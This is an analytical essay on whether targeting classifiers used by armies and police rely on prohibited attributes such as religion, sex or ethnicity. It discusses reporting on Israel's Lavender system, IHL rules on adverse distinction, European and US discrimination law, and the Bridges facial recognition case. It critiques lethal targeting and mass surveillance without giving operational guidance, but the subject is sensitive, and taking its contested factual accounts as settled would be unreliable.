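# Verifying that a targeting classifier does not rely on legally prohibited attributes

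## Targeting classifiers and the claim to be verified

A targeting classifier is a trained model that scores or labels people or objects as possible targets of attack or police action. Armed forces use these models to search surveillance data for suspected fighters, and police use them to find wanted people on camera or to choose whom to investigate. The law restricts basing such decisions on protected attributes, which are personal characteristics such as race, religion or sex. The restrictions on armed forces come mainly from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and those on police come mainly from human rights and discrimination law.

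A model can use a protected attribute even if nobody intended it to and the data has no field for that attribute. A surname, home district or circle of phone contacts may reveal a person's religion almost as reliably as an explicit record of it. A government that wants to field a targeting classifier lawfully therefore has reason to show that the model's output does not depend on such attributes, and the people the model scores can reasonably doubt that claim.

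### From data to a flag

A classifier takes in features, which are numbers recording measurable facts about a case, such as how many calls a person made last month, how often they changed phones, and how many of their contacts are on a watch list. To build the classifier, developers also need labels, which are the right answers for some of the cases ("member of an armed group", "not a member"). A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs on the labelled cases come close to the labels. The trained classifier can then give a score to someone who has no label, for instance between 1 and 100.

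A threshold determines which scores cause the system to flag a person. With a threshold of 80, the system flags a person who scores 83 but not one who scores 75. If a commander lowers the threshold to 70, the system flags both, even though the model has not changed. A flagged person who is not a lawful target, or not a suspect, is a false positive. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives.

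Labels are especially hard to obtain in war because an army may have a list of confirmed fighters but seldom has one of confirmed civilians. Developers can work around this with positive-unlabeled learning, in which they label a small set of confirmed members of the armed group and leave everyone else unlabeled. The procedure then looks for unlabeled people who resemble the confirmed members. The resulting score measures resemblance to known cases, and how well it predicts membership depends on who was in the labeled set.

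### Records and images, advice and attack

Some targeting classifiers work on records, such as phone data, contacts, payments and movements, while others work on images or video. Project Maven, a US military programme that began with drone footage, works on images. So does face recognition, which Israeli intelligence officials told the New York Times is in use in Gaza, according to Ynetnews. The difference matters for verification because a table of records may have a separate column for sex or religion, which a developer can delete. In an image, skin colour, dress and apparent age are spread across thousands of pixels, so a developer cannot delete them in the same way.

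Systems that classify objects can have the same problem. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of software for recognising protected buildings that is trained on data in which Western architecture, such as that of churches, is the model for civilian objects everywhere. Such a system never scores a person, but it could leave one religion's buildings less protected than another's.

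Targeting classifiers also differ in what happens after they flag a target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention, while a decision support system informs people who then decide. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* makes this distinction and adds that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead to lethal action at once, while one by a decision support system causes harm only if a human acts on it. That human step is a safeguard to the extent that the person actually examines the case. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions.

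### Lavender

The Israeli system Lavender is among the most widely reported targeting classifiers, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from one investigation. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the system was meant to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

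The inputs came from mass surveillance. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal and technical analysis of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) list phone locations, communications and their metadata, video surveillance, drone and satellite imagery, payments, movements, and information on family relations and social structures. Their list comes from journalists' work, so it is not independent confirmation. Human Rights Watch (2024) found more direct evidence in a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool used positive-unlabeled learning, and the officer said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It also cites a 2021 book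 by the unit's commander, which describes a similar "target machine" and mentions features that might raise suspicion, such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

According to Abraham, almost everyone in Gaza received a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The training data contained the characteristics of known operatives, but a source who had worked with the data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry. If so, some of the training labels were wrong, and even a model that reproduced them perfectly would have repeated those errors across the general population. One senior officer said that the army also lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that in periods when it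 used a wider definition of an operative, the machine began to flag police and civil defence staff.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence personnel checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected. They concluded that it was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then authorised its general use. This figure is usually reported as accuracy, but precision is the more exact term because the sample came only from people already flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged, whereas the false positive rate is the share flagged among all people who are not lawful targets. If the system flagged 37,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents and was wrong about one in ten, 3,700 people were false positives. That is 10 percent of those flagged but less than 0.2 percent of the residents who were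 not militants, and a party that wants to reassure will be tempted to quote the second figure.

It is also unclear what counted as correct in the sample check. Hamas ran ministries and a police force, so belonging to Hamas is a broader category than belonging to its military wing, and Abraham's sources did not always distinguish between the two.

The sources said that before a strike on a junior suspect, officers did verify that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check took about 20 seconds. The officers were openly using a protected attribute to decide cases after the model had produced its output. Examining the model alone would have missed this use of sex, whether or not IHL prohibits it.

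The Israeli military (Israel Defense Forces, IDF) disputes the core of this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. A fuller statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that helps analysts connect data points about operatives. Under IDF rules, a database entry can never be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides on the strike.

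The two accounts differ over what Lavender is and how officers used it. The Unit 8200 presentation makes it hard to deny that the military had a predictive tool of this type, but it does not prove that Lavender was that tool or that officers followed its output as the sources describe. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe a 2026 film by the same reporter as based on interviews with 24 soldiers. The film adds less corroboration than that number suggests, because some of the testimony had already appeared in the earlier investigations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems. None of these sources reports a test of whether Lavender's scores depended on a protected attribute.

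### A police system

Sfera, the face recognition system on the Moscow metro, identifies people, whereas Lavender reportedly rated them. In face recognition generally, a network converts the face on camera into a list of numbers, and the software compares that list with the lists for stored photographs to score how alike the faces are. If a score is above a threshold, the system alerts an officer. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems and authoritarian rule, reports that Sfera draws on databases from outside law enforcement, including those of public services, local administration and the passport authorities. The study describes similarly broad data access for the IJOP, a police data platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, which is connected even to records of second-hand car sales.

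A protected attribute can enter a system like Sfera through the classifier itself or through the watch list. The classifier may confuse faces from one ethnic group more often than faces from another. Or the police may have put people on the watch list because of their religion, in which case even a classifier that made no mistakes would identify them to the police.

### The claim

The statement that a developer or a government would have to support can be put as follows:

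> For a given model, population and list of protected attributes, the model's output does not rely on those attributes, either directly or through proxies.

A classifier relies directly on a prohibited attribute if changing only the recorded attribute changes the output. The claim that the classifier does not rely on the attribute also fails if a proxy influences the output. A proxy is a feature, or a quantity computed inside the model, that is associated with the attribute.

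Each term in the claim limits what it covers. The claim must specify the population, because a surname may reveal religion in one city but not in another. It must also name each attribute, because evidence about reliance on sex does not show whether the classifier relies on ethnicity. Finally, it must specify which output it covers. Suppose a person's religion changes their score from 72 to 76. If the threshold is 80, the person is not flagged at either score, so a claim that religion does not affect flags still holds. If the threshold is lowered to 75, that claim becomes false even though the model has not changed. If the threshold is likely to change, the claim should therefore be about scores.

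A claim of good average accuracy is much easier to support. An evaluator draws a random sample, finds out the truth about each case and counts how many the classifier got right. If it got 90 percent of 300 cases right, its true accuracy is likely to be within about three and a half percentage points of 90, however the model works internally. The Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did roughly this, and it was a sensible way to estimate precision, provided that the checkers judged each case correctly.

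The same sample could not have shown that Lavender's scores did not rely on a protected attribute. Two models could each flag 1,000 people and be right about 900, with the first wrongly flagging 100 people because they have second-hand phones and the second wrongly flagging 100 because they regularly attend one denomination's prayers. Both models have a precision of 90 percent, but only the second relies on religion. Measuring accuracy compares a model's outputs with the truth and does not show which attributes produced them.

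Testing many cases also helps less when the claim is a negative. One clear case in which religion alone changed the score refutes the claim, but no number of cases without reliance proves it. Suppose an evaluator had a perfect test for reliance, applied it to 300 randomly chosen residents and found none. At 95 percent confidence, that result is still compatible with reliance in up to 1 percent of the population, which in Gaza would have meant 23,000 people. An error of one percentage point is trivial when estimating an average, but here the people affected could be an entire small religious minority.

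No perfect test exists for reliance on a prohibited attribute. An evaluator testing for reliance on religion has to know people's religion, which the data may not record, and has to identify its proxies, for which there is no complete list. Test results also become outdated. SIPRI notes that conditions on the ground shift during a conflict until the training data no longer match them, so a feature that was unrelated to ethnicity when the evaluator tested the model may become correlated with it after a wave of displacement.

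### Who has to be convinced, and what they can see

How much an evaluator can verify depends on access, which comes in three main levels. With queries only, the evaluator can submit cases and read the scores. With the full model, the evaluator can also inspect its internal numbers and follow a computation from input to output. With the training data as well, the evaluator can examine the labels and trace a suspicious pattern to its origin. Only this last level would reliably reveal a problem like the civil defence workers reportedly included in Lavender's training set.

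The parties who might need convincing are usually placed as follows.

| Party | Usual access |
|---|---|
| Developer | Full model and most of the training data, though an army may withhold the intelligence behind the labels |
| Buyer, such as a defence ministry or police force | Queries; the model and data only if the contract provides for them |
| Legal reviewer of a new weapon | Whatever the developer and buyer pass on, often documents and test results |
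| Court | What it can order the parties to disclose, within the limits of state secrecy |
| Adversary | None by consent; it can observe whom the other side attacks |
| Public | None, apart from official statements, leaks and journalism |

The parties with the most access tend to have the most to gain from a favourable answer, while the adversary and the scored population, who have the most reason to doubt it, have the least access. Human Rights Watch said that without access to Lavender, it could not fully establish which data points raise a person's score.

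A government has reason to keep a classifier's features secret, because a list of them could help people evade the system. It could instead allow outsiders only to query the model. They would still have to verify that the model they queried was the one deployed in the field, with the same training and the same threshold, which in Lavender's case reportedly changed with each day's demand for targets.

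## Which attributes the law of armed conflict forbids

International humanitarian law (IHL) requires armed forces to distinguish people they may attack from people they may not. It also prohibits some distinctions between people, such as those based on race, religion or sex. Lawyers disagree about whether this prohibition applies when an army chooses targets, or only to how it treats people it already holds.

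### The distinctions that IHL requires

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants. Henckaerts lists this rule first among the customary rules in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*. Customary rules bind the parties whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. Under these rules, all members of a state's armed forces are combatants except medical and religious personnel. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by firing on soldiers. Nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). That covers prisoners, people left defenceless by wounds, and soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape.

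In a war between states, a uniform usually establishes a person's status, but it seldom does in a non-international armed conflict, where at least one side is an armed group. SIPRI explains that combatant status does not technically exist in such a conflict, so people become lawful targets mainly through their conduct, or through functions that indicate membership of the group. A classifier then has to infer membership from indirect signs, some of which are also proxies for religion or ethnicity.

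An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The principle of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

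These rules sometimes require an armed force to notice a protected attribute. IHL protects army chaplains because of their function, so a system that screens for protected people has to recognise a religious role. Sex, age and disability can affect how much harm an attack does to a person. *Addressing the Non-Homogenous Nature of the Civilian Population* (Timmermans 2022) cites research in which women made up 9 percent of people killed by gunfire but 34 percent of those killed by explosive weapons. SIPRI argues that the duty of precaution obliges parties to take such differences into account. Deleting every protected attribute from every military system could therefore leave some civilians less protected. IHL prohibits *adverse* distinctions, meaning unfavourable ones, so the claim worth verifying is that a protected attribute does not help to make someone a target.

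### The prohibited grounds

Common Article 3 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which applies to non-international conflicts, lists race, colour, religion or faith, sex, birth and wealth as prohibited grounds. The two Additional Protocols of 1977 add language, political or other opinion, national or social origin, and "other status". Rule 88 of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law has the same longer list and applies in both international and non-international conflicts. The ICRC's online casebook also lists nationality.

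Each of these lists ends with an open-ended phrase such as "any other similar criteria". *Or any other similar criteria* (2021) argues that in common Article 3 this phrase covers sexual orientation and gender identity. The lists do not mention age or disability, so these also have to be covered by such a phrase. An evaluator therefore cannot simply copy the protected attributes from a treaty, and should be ready to justify leaving one out.

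Belonging to a listed group does not by itself make a difference in treatment unlawful. SIPRI draws on human rights law for a test of when a distinction is arbitrary, and therefore impermissible:

1. The distinction leads to treatment that is unfavourable to the person.
2. Other people in a relevantly similar situation receive better treatment.
3. The difference rests on an identifiable status or characteristic, such as race, gender or age.
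4. The difference has no objective and reasonable justification.

Suppose that two shopkeepers, both civilians, have the same phone records, and that a classifier flags only the one who attends a minority's prayers. The flag exposes him to attack because of his religion. The question is then whether the army can justify treating the two differently. His attendance does not show that he has joined an armed group, even if the group recruits only from that minority and attendance therefore makes membership more likely. If an army could attack members of a religion because some of them fight, civilian status would give the rest little protection.

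SIPRI's test relies partly on George Dvaladze's work. In a discussion of his book *Equality and Non-Discrimination in Armed Conflict*, Dvaladze (2024) argues that "adverse distinction" in IHL and "discrimination" in human rights law in effect mean the same thing. On his account, a party can discriminate without intending to, and it cannot justify treating people differently by citing stereotypes, tradition or administrative convenience. Discrimination can also be indirect, when a rule treats everyone alike but harms one group more. A developer therefore cannot fully defend a classifier by saying that nobody meant it to use religion, or that it applies the same threshold to everyone.

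A test for discrimination must compare people with the same status under IHL. A prisoner of war cannot complain of discrimination merely because a civilian internee lives under different rules, since IHL prescribes the difference. For a targeting classifier, the relevant comparison is usually between civilians.

### Whether the prohibition governs targeting

It is well established that the prohibition covers people in the power of a party, such as prisoners of war and detainees. A person whom a drone is watching is not obviously in anyone's power. The argument that the prohibition protects this person too can be set out in four steps:

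1. Parties must apply IHL without adverse distinction.
2. IHL includes the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.
3. An army applies those rules when it selects targets.
4. An army must therefore select targets without adverse distinction.

The second and third steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on whether the first step holds for all of IHL or only for part of it.

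Dvaladze holds that the prohibition on discrimination applies to all of international humanitarian law (IHL), including the rules on planning and executing attacks. He reasons that discrimination is by definition arbitrary and so can never be militarily necessary. An army may treat a fighter differently from a civilian because IHL requires it to, but IHL does not permit it to treat one civilian worse than another because of ethnicity. He proposes reading the existing rules on attacks together with the prohibition. In practice, an army would have to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and give warnings without disadvantaging a protected group.

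The texts give some support to the view that the ban on adverse distinction covers attacks. Rule 88 of the ICRC's study of customary law prohibits adverse distinction "in the application of international humanitarian law", with no exception for attacks. According to Timmermans, the study found no indication that any rule allowed adverse distinction, and no state claiming that one did. She also points to Article 49(4) of Additional Protocol I, which makes the protocol's rules on protecting civilians additional to those in Part II of the Fourth Geneva Convention. Part II prohibits adverse distinction and, according to the ICRC's 1958 commentary, aims to restrict how belligerents conduct hostilities. But making one set of rules additional to another does not clearly extend a condition in one to the other.

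An argument from the preamble to Additional Protocol I is even weaker, because the relevant sentence does not address distinctions by race or sex. It requires parties to apply the protocol fully to all protected persons "without any adverse distinction" based on the nature or origin of the conflict, or on the causes for which the parties fight, as *Equality of Belligerents between States and Armed Groups* shows by quoting it at greater length. This prevents a victim of aggression from denying protection to the aggressor's population.

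Opponents can also point out that Additional Protocol I does not include the prohibition among its rules on the conduct of hostilities. Rule 88 appears in the customary study's part on the treatment of civilians and persons *hors de combat*, and Timmermans notes that the chapter covers only persons *hors de combat* and civilians in a party's power. States also mostly mention the prohibition in that context. Timmermans finds only rare exceptions, such as a Canadian military manual that treats non-discrimination as an operational principle, and UN General Assembly resolutions calling on Myanmar to stop military operations against civilians in ethnic areas.

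Rule 88's position under the study's headings seems a poor reason to narrow its general wording, because no treaty adopted those headings. The thin state practice is a more serious difficulty, because customary law depends on what states do and accept as law. But states' silence about attacks is ambiguous, since a state that mentions the prohibition only when discussing prisoners has not claimed a right to discriminate when it attacks.

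In a 2025 SIPRI analysis, Bruun and Bo concluded that whether the prohibition covers targeting is an open question, and they asked states to say how they interpret it. Some experts and states accept that it does, but most states have not addressed the point. Alexander Breitegger, an ICRC legal adviser who took part in the discussion of Dvaladze's book, likewise described the matter as under examination. Bruun and Bo add that even states that reject applying the prohibition to targeting arguably have to prevent discriminatory effects, because they must in any case take constant care to spare civilians.

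Proving a violation would be difficult even if the wider reading prevailed. Breitegger notes that a court would have to compare similar attacks in similar situations to find discrimination in a proportionality assessment, and that the information needed, especially about military advantage, is rarely available. Dvaladze himself accepts that such a finding may be impossible. A classifier could make part of the comparison easier, because an evaluator can give the same model two nearly identical cases. But the evaluator would not learn from this how a commander weighed the military advantage of a strike.

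### Whether the prohibition would add anything

An attack on a civilian is unlawful whatever the civilian's religion, so it may seem pointless to argue about whether the attack was also discriminatory. The legal scholar Peter Westen made a general version of this objection in the 1980s, when he called equality an "empty idea". He argued that once the law has settled what each person is owed, a rule that everyone must receive it equally adds nothing.

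Vanessa Murphy, another ICRC legal adviser in the discussion with Dvaladze, replies that rules against discrimination prohibit some conduct that no other rule covers. Dvaladze agrees but thinks such gaps are uncommon because IHL already has detailed rules on most major humanitarian concerns. Murphy thinks the gaps are wider where gender is involved, since feminist scholars have argued that IHL deals more thoroughly with problems men typically face in war. She also argues that treating each violation separately hides the pattern connecting them.

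The Kenyan lawyer Nelly Kamunde concedes to Westen that the right to life exists without the word "equal" in front of it, but she says equality becomes important when some people enjoy the right less than others because of their characteristics. She distinguishes a first layer of violation, such as an unlawful attack on civilian property, from a second layer, in which the attacker singles out a particular group. Her example is the Soviet bombing of farmland in Afghanistan in 1984, which punished areas where resistance was strong. She suggests that the two layers could support separate charges.

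Unlike Murphy's reply, Kamunde's presupposes that the attacker has already broken some other rule. This difference matters for a classifier's errors because IHL does not treat every mistaken attack on a civilian as a violation. If the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target and reasonably judged the person to be a fighter, the death may be a lawful mistake. Suppose a classifier produces 100 such mistakes, and 80 of the victims come from a religious minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Investigators who examined each strike separately might find nothing unlawful, but a rule against adverse distinction would apply to the pattern. Once the army knows about the pattern, the duty of precaution would also require it to act, so the rule against adverse distinction adds most before anyone has noticed the pattern.

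### When a crude target profile is unlawful

An army can also break the law by using a poor target profile, whether or not the prohibition of adverse distinction applies to attacks. A target profile is the set of characteristics a system looks for, such as the shape of a tank or a pattern of phone use.

A profile that captures many civilians may breach the principle of distinction, but experts whom SIPRI consulted disagreed about how specific a profile must be. Some thought very general profiles were hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person individually and in context. Others stressed that IHL gives parties broad discretion in designing profiles. IHL does not expressly forbid using identity markers to recognise combatants in a war between states. According to SIPRI, however, parties' discretion does not extend to criteria that are unreasonable and lead to foreseeable, systematic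 errors.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction when they say the weapons' errors violate it. The principle prohibits making civilians the object of attack and carrying out indiscriminate attacks. That wording supports a difference between aiming at civilians and hitting them by mistake, but the attacker still has separate duties to resolve doubt and to take precautions.

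Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The article does not define doubt as a percentage, although a classifier's score is often read as if it were a probability. Even if a classifier had the 90 percent precision reported for Lavender, a flag alone would leave a one in ten chance that the person is a civilian. Whether that is enough doubt to trigger the presumption of civilian status is a legal judgement that the score cannot settle.

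The duty to verify targets comes from Article 57 of the same protocol. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides it into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. On his reading, the duty is to verify the specific target selected for attack. Suppose an operator launches an autonomous weapon to search an area for two hours. The operator may have approved the target profile but cannot yet know who will match it, so Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully fulfil the duty at launch.

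ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives a larger role to the assessment before launch. Commanders must ensure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, which the ICRC considers realistic only under strict limits on targets, place and time. The ICRC regards people as especially difficult targets because their status can change quickly, and it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target them. On either account, showing that a profile is reasonable in general does not verify that a person it selects is a lawful target.

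A person using a decision support system can still check its recommendations. SIPRI considers it a breach of the duty of precaution if that person acts on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or checking further. Negligence can be enough, so nobody has to prove that the user or developer intended harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI can reproduce discrimination in ways that are often difficult to detect. It is harder to call the user negligent if the bias really was undetectable, but a state that never tests for bias should not be excused because it did not know about the bias.

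Systems that look for civilians raise a related problem under the principle of proportionality. If a model estimates civilian presence from phone activity, it will miss people without phones, so the commander will underestimate the harm to civilians. SIPRI argues that leaving whole groups out of the data shows a failure to take precautions.

### Hard cases

**Men of military age.** A signature strike is an attack on people whose behaviour or circumstances fit a pattern but whose identity the attacker does not know. According to Timmermans, US signature strikes against suspected terrorists treated all military-age men in certain areas as targets, and so discriminated by age, gender and place of residence. She traces such practices to the assumption that women and children are the typical civilians. The Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić relied on the same assumption when he claimed to have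 respected civilian immunity at Srebrenica by freeing women, children and the elderly.

Sex and age are weak evidence that someone is a fighter. If a village of 1,000 people has 30 fighters, all among its 300 men of military age, knowing that someone is a man of military age raises the chance that he is a fighter from 3 percent to 10 percent. The other 270 men are civilians. An attack based only on sex and age breaches the principle of distinction and ignores the presumption of civilian status. Dvaladze adds that a targeting decision based on prejudice, without verified information about a person's status or conduct, also violates the prohibition of adverse distinction.

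A classifier is harder to judge when being male adds a few points to a score that depends on hundreds of other features. If the armed group has no female fighters, removing sex from the data could cause the classifier to flag more women, all of them wrongly. An army might therefore have an objective and reasonable justification for using sex to rule people out. The reported check that Lavender's targets were male could save a woman whom the system had flagged by mistake, but it could do almost nothing to verify that a man was a fighter.

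In a war between states, almost all soldiers in an enemy army may share one nationality, so a classifier that recognises the army's uniforms will flag people of that nationality far more often than others. This disparity does not make the classifier unlawful. A foreign volunteer in the enemy's armed forces is a combatant, while a civilian citizen of the enemy state is not. The ICRC casebook therefore does not treat distinctions that follow from a person's status under IHL as adverse.

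A classifier that flagged people for holding the enemy's passport would expose civilians to attack and breach the principle of distinction, however broadly or narrowly the prohibition of adverse distinction applies. An evaluator who finds that flags correlate with nationality therefore has to check whether membership of the armed forces explains the correlation.

Breitegger describes deaf people who do not react to spoken commands, blind people whose unfolding canes look like weapons, and people with intellectual impairments who run towards the fighting in excitement. A system trained to treat such behaviour as hostile could flag these people without any record of their disabilities. Even though the same rule would apply to everyone, it would harm disabled people much more.

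Whether this rule is adverse distinction depends on three disputed points: whether the prohibition covers targeting, whether disability counts as a "similar" criterion, and whether the danger to soldiers justifies the rule. The rule is easier to assess under the duty of precaution. Failing to answer an order is not direct participation in hostilities, and developers can foresee that some civilians will be unable to answer. Breitegger cites estimates that people with disabilities of all kinds make up about 16 percent of any population and between 18 and 30 percent in armed conflict. Soldiers at a checkpoint may have only seconds to decide, which limits what they can feasibly verify, but a developer who has months to train and test the system does not have that excuse.

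Participants in SIPRI's workshop considered an imaginary loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its designers had trained it to hold fire when a person raised both arms above the head. Several participants objected that gestures of surrender differ between cultures, and that the weapon could kill a soldier who surrendered in another way. Surrenders are rare and seldom appear in datasets, so more data would be hard to obtain. The participants broadly agreed that an autonomous weapon unable to recognise culturally specific gestures could not lawfully attack people.

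Article 41 of Additional Protocol I supports them. It protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances *should* recognise, as *hors de combat*, so a state cannot escape responsibility by fielding a weapon that detects only one gesture of surrender. The adverse distinction argument is also stronger here than for civilians in general, because a soldier who has clearly surrendered is *hors de combat* even before capture, and the customary study places Rule 88 among the rules on treating such people. If the munition kills soldiers who surrender in one culture's way but not those who surrender in another's, the difference may amount to adverse distinction by national or social origin, even though the munition has no data on their origins.

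## Discrimination law and the duty to check police systems

Lawyers dispute whether the ban on adverse distinction covers an army's choice of targets, but discrimination law clearly binds police forces. Countries differ over what a person must prove about a classifier, and over whether the police must look for bias before anyone complains.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU and UK law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, without a proportionate justification.

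A classifier can discriminate directly even if its data has no field for the attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points to cases in which courts treated a criterion as "inextricably linked" to an attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. UK courts accept such a link only if everyone the criterion disadvantages has the attribute. In their standard example, *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool let people of state pension age in free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so between 60 and 64 only men had to pay, and the rule discriminated directly by sex.

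The EU Court of Justice applies a looser test. It held that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require such signs, even though the ban would also affect people who wear them for political reasons. But it refused to treat a person's country of birth as inextricably linked to their ethnic origin. A combination of features can also be inextricably linked to a protected attribute. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, attendance and age together can identify former pupils who must be male, though attendance alone may reveal little about sex.

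Direct discrimination does not require intent, and police generally cannot justify it. The Court of Justice barred insurers from using sex to set premiums even though sex helps predict claims. By the same reasoning, a police force could not justify using religion in a classifier by showing that it improved accuracy.

To prove direct discrimination, a claimant needs evidence of the reason for a particular result. For example, if a man who attends Friday prayers at a mosque scores 83 against a threshold of 80, but would score 76 without the prayers in his record, that suggests his attendance caused the flag. According to Weerts and colleagues, the criterion must have significantly influenced the outcome, but it need not be the main cause. Comparing how often the classifier flags different groups is not enough, because a difference could have other causes.

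Group comparisons are the central evidence in indirect discrimination claims. Suppose a classifier flags 3 percent of a city's minority residents (300 of 10,000) and 1 percent of its other residents (900 of 90,000). A claimant could rely on that disparity without knowing how the model works. The police could then try to justify it, perhaps by showing that the classifier depends on home district, that district helps predict burglary, and that no less harmful feature would work equally well.

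Weerts and colleagues warn against using their tests to certify a model as lawful. The courts have not settled how close a link must be, and recognise forms of direct discrimination that the tests do not cover.

### Intent in United States law

American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, but disparate treatment is narrower than direct discrimination in Europe. It requires either intentional discrimination or an explicit classification by the attribute. Weerts and colleagues note that most scholars have therefore assumed a developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving the attribute out of the model, unless somebody chose the other features to disadvantage a group.

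The equal protection clause of the US Constitution follows the same approach. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a written test for police recruits that Black applicants failed far more often than white ones, the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the clause. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), it added that officials must have acted because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Officials therefore do not violate the clause merely by using a classifier they know flags one group more often. To show intent, a claimant would look for emails, design documents and the reasons for choosing each feature, and could use the unequal results as circumstantial evidence.

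Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including many police departments. Justice Department regulations used to extend this to practices with unjustified discriminatory effects. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals could not sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to begin repealing such rules, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. The example of 3 percent against 1 percent would be the start of a case in London or Brussels, but a federal case against an American police department would now also need evidence of intent.

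### The Bridges case

UK public authorities also have a duty that applies whether or not anyone has proved discrimination. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality in their work. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this public sector equality duty to live facial recognition.

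South Wales Police used a system called AFR Locate at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras on vehicles and poles captured the faces of passers-by, and NEC's NeoFace Watch software compared them with a watch list. A police officer checked each possible match and decided whether to notify colleagues nearby. The system may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of them those of people the police did not suspect of anything.

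Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had filmed him twice. In December 2017 the police used the system on a busy shopping street, with watch lists that included every suspect in the force's area. It produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. In March 2018 they used it outside a defence exhibition, where it produced one correct match and no false ones. Bridges lost in the Divisional Court in 2019 and appealed.

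The appeal succeeded on three grounds: the force's use of the system was not "in accordance with the law", which the right to private life requires; its data protection impact assessment was deficient; and the force had breached the equality duty. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

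The lower court had seen "an air of unreality" in Bridges's equality argument because nobody had produced firm evidence that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal thought this was backwards. The duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking information it ought to consider, so the authority must take reasonable steps to find out whether a policy that seems neutral could harm one group more. It may have to acquire that information if none is available. The duty also applies before and during a trial of new technology, and the authority cannot delegate it.

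In their defence, the police pointed to the officer who checked each match. The judges held that this check did not fulfil the duty, because the duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision. They added that people also misidentify strangers, as judges regularly warn juries. Checking individual matches also would not have revealed whether the force's software was biased.

The police also relied on an analysis by one of their own officers, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts:

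| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 18% |
| All | 82 | 208 | 28% |

Edgell also found that 98 percent of the people correctly matched and 98.5 percent of those wrongly matched were "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity. The table hardly supports his conclusion about sex, although many of the false alerts for women came from two people on the watch list whose faces had unusually generic features.

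The judges' more basic objection was that Edgell had counted only people who triggered an alert and did not know who else had walked past. His figures imply about 205 false alerts for white people and 3 for everyone else. If the cameras had scanned 180,000 white people and 20,000 others, the false positive rate would have been about 0.11 percent for white people and 0.015 percent for the rest. With 199,000 white people and 1,000 others, the rates would have been 0.10 percent and 0.3 percent. The same alerts are therefore consistent with a bias in either direction.

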